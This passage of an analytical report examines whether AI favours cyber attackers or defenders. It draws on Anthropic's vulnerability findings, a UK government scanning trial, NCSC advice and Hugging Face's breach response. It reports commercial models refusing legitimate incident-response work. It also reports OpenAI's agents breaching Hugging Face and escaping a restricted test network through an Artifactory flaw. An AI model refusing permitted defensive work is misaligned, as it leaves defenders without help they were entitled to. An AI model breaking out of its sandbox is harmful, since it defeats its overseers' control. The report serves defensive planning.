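Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings it had checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawals than fixes. That is weak evidence, since 2,096 reports still had no outcome and maintainers can reject a false report faster than they can fix a real flaw. The withdrawals made up just under 10% of the reports sent to maintainers, which would fit Anthropic's rate if few of the other reports turned out to be false. But the developer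 of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only one of five reported vulnerabilities.

In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. If a second defender can find a flaw independently, an attacker may also be able to find it, so a long queue of unreported findings is a risk. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

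Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A British government trial provides some support for his view.

### The British government's trial

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's science and technology department, ran weekly sessions in which government teams used leading models to search for flaws. Nine organisations took part over a month, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The teams searched only code the government had already published. It had passed a review before publication, so they could send it to AI companies with little further checking.

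Each team built its own tools. One team put every project through six stages, using agents that challenged each other's conclusions, and then a person checked the results line by line. Another ran ordinary scanners first, then used models to examine the results and determine whether several small flaws could be combined into an attack. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse.

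The teams reported 407 findings. The critical ones could have let attackers bypass sign-in, read private data or run their own code. One flaw in the automation behind an important digital service could have let an outsider obtain secret keys and perhaps alter the service's code. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding the specialists' time. If someone costing £50 an hour spent an hour checking each finding, the checking would cost about £20,000, more than the models.

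Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place. The government did not say how many findings fell at each level of severity, how many of the less serious flaws departments fixed, or how many false alarms they rejected. It also reported no comparison with specialists using only ordinary scanners, so the trial shows that the method worked but not how much the models added.

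The organisers concluded that how a team used a model mattered more than which model it chose. With good tools and well-defined tasks, many of the strongest models did about equally well at scanning code. This agrees with Schneier about finding flaws, but it does not mean the models are equally good at exploiting them. Their results on AISI's ranges differed greatly.

The trial covered source code, not the detection of intruders on a live network. The government planned to extend it to private code and more departments. Martin reported in November that the government had also expanded Project DROMOS, originally a four-week pilot, to live systems. The project found hundreds of potential problems there, some of them critical, though these may include false alarms.

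### Hugging Face's response to the July breach

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model was helping to sort security alerts, and that links between several alerts revealed the breach. AI agents then read the attack log, reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

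Hugging Face estimates that the investigation took hours, when such work usually takes days. No second team did the same work by hand for comparison, so the time saved is an informed guess. But the speed was useful, because a company has to know which passwords an intruder has taken before it can be sure of replacing them all.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the commercial models that refused much of this work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The investigation required Hugging Face to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

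AI was less successful at stopping the attack. Hugging Face's systems produced alerts while the agents were active, but did not give them enough priority or connect them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents moved through the network over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

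In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argued that restrictions on commercial models may make people less safe, because they hinder defenders while attackers can use unrestricted models. The case supports him on incident response. But Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and advised companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack. Brackwell probably has neither the computers nor the staff for this, so it would do better to arrange in advance for help from a security firm with approved access.

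### Who gains more

The NCSC's annual review, as Martin reports, predicts that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they control their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. In September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. His warning about the present is compatible with the review's prediction, because the review describes an advantage that defenders would have to work for.

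#### Searching first and fixing once

A software maker can search its code for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet use them against customers. Mozilla's results show how much this can achieve. But Brackwell buys most of its software, so it depends on the makers to search it. If a maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody to repair its programs. Attackers can also use the same models to search open-source code, including the code that the British government tested.

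One fix can protect every user of a program, but only if they install it. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same software and its maker fixes a serious flaw. If 90% of them install the update within a month, 1,000 shops remain open to a thief who scans the internet for them. A gang using AI agents can cheaply try to break into all 1,000.

A single fix protects many companies only if they share the flaw. If Brackwell replaces an exposed password or corrects a badly configured server, no other company becomes safer. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with exposed passwords and keys, so even perfect software would not have stopped most of their break-ins.

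#### One opening is enough

An attacker needs only one way in. If a company has *N* flaws and the attacker has a chance *q* of finding and exploiting each one, the chance of getting in is:

chance of a way in = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Repairing many flaws doesn't necessarily make a company safer if attackers' models improve at the same time. In an invented example, a company has 20 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each, so the attacker gets in 64% of the time. Fixing half of the flaws lowers this to 40%. But if a better model meanwhile raises the attacker's chance per flaw to 20%, the ten remaining flaws give an 89% chance of getting in.

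After the break-in, similar arithmetic favours the defender, who has to notice only one of the intruder's actions. If an intruder takes 30 actions inside the network and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the company catches the intruder 79% of the time. Agents that try many things give the defender many such chances. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, and failed actions can also leave traces. But an alarm helps only if somebody responds before the data is gone.

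#### The time it takes to install a patch

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk to days, according to the NCSC, which expects AI to reduce it further. Many organisations need far longer to install a patch. In healthcare, patching software takes 491 days on average, according to Jen Roberts, an American health research official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. The NCSC also found that even state-linked attackers often used flaws that already had a patch.

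If attackers produce an exploit before the company installs the patch, the company is exposed for:

exposed time = time to install the patch − time to produce an exploit

If attackers need five days to produce an exploit, a company that installs patches in six days is exposed for one day, and a hospital that takes 491 days is exposed for 486. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company's exposure rises to five days and the hospital's to 490. Faster exploits therefore make a large difference to an organisation that patches quickly but almost none to one that was already exposed for more than a year. The hospital is at greater risk from more attackers becoming able to exploit unpatched flaws.

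#### Mistakes cost defenders more

Attackers usually know when they have succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware sends back a signal. Automated tools can learn from these results, but a defender often can't tell whether a measure prevented an attack. Martin reported that Chismon also pointed out that a failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, while a defender who makes a mistake on a live system can cause the disruption the measure was meant to prevent. For example, a faulty patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff.

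More patches make this harder to avoid. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month in autumn 2026. If Brackwell installs 50 updates a month and one in 200 causes an outage, it has an outage every four months on average. If the number of updates triples and the failure rate stays the same, it has one about every six weeks. Brackwell can reduce the risk by testing each update first, but that gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

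#### An advantage that depends on the defender

The NCSC sees only a remote chance that everyone will have AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expects a large proportion of systems to become more vulnerable while others keep pace with the threat. Anthropic expects the new models to make software much safer in the long run, but sees a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

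If attackers and defenders eventually have equally good tools for finding flaws, other differences will decide who has the advantage. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests these could be niche skills, attacks involving physical equipment and help from insiders. More defensive AI would not necessarily protect a company from an employee who already has access.

The evidence suggests that well-funded software makers have gained the most so far, because they can search their own code for flaws and distribute the fixes. Companies like Brackwell benefit only once they install those fixes, and until then they face attackers with better tools. The NCSC's November reports do not show that either attackers or defenders have a clear advantage.

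### The NCSC's advice

In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC warned organisations to expect many patches as AI exposed years of neglected technical problems. It advised them to start with internet-facing systems and to turn on automatic updates, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Owners of old systems whose makers no longer supply updates have to replace them or add other protection.

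The agency made its advice more urgent on 1 December, after the Astra models had beaten Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports its main recommendations:

- Disconnect anything from the internet that does not need to be there, and put many of the remaining systems behind a sign-in or a company VPN.
- Patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and monitor them continuously.
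- Replace or remove internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, or require a second proof of identity where passkeys are not possible.
- Keep tested backups, rehearse the response to an attack and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that did not meet its basic standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable. It told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

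Patching within hours is hard to reconcile with Chismon's warning about mistakes. The agency partly addresses this conflict in its guidance on automation, where it tells defenders to consider how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result would be. By these criteria, Brackwell could let employees' browsers update automatically but should have a person present when it patches its order database.

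Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and said that safe autonomous defence was still unsolved. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of agents that will detect and block attacks. Until such systems work, Chismon advised organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

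### Which defences have faced AI-run attacks

Little of this advice has faced a direct test against agents:

| Measure | Evidence from AI-run attacks |
|---|---|
| Following many standard practices together | On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but both Astra models succeeded in every completed run |
| Monitoring, with people who respond | Hugging Face detected and removed the agents, but only after they had taken data |
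| Separated networks | OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test network |
| Fast patching | Expected to help, but not tested separately |
| Strong sign-in | Expected to help, but not tested separately |

Zero Energy tested a combination of measures, so its results don't show which of them stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether any of them slowed the Astra models. The test network had no defenders, so the results also don't show how much protection a security team would have added. Hugging Face's experience is the better evidence on monitoring, although it is only one case and the agents made little effort to work slowly.

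The escape from OpenAI's test network shows that separation depends on the security of the software controlling any permitted route. The network allowed the agents only to install software through an intermediary, a product called Artifactory. Forlini reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Separation still made the escape harder, because the agents had to find that flaw first.

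Fast patching removes flaws that have a patch, whoever is attacking, but it can't remove a zero-day or an exposed password. Passkeys should stop a thief who has tricked Brackwell's clerk into giving up a password, though they may not stop one who steals an access token. Backups let a company recover from ransomware, but they do not stop a gang from publishing stolen customer records.

Researchers could measure these effects by running the same model on two copies of a range that differ in only one defence. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 12 runs on each copy would cost about $4,000 in model fees. If the model succeeded in all 12 runs on one copy and only six on the other, the difference would probably not be due to chance.
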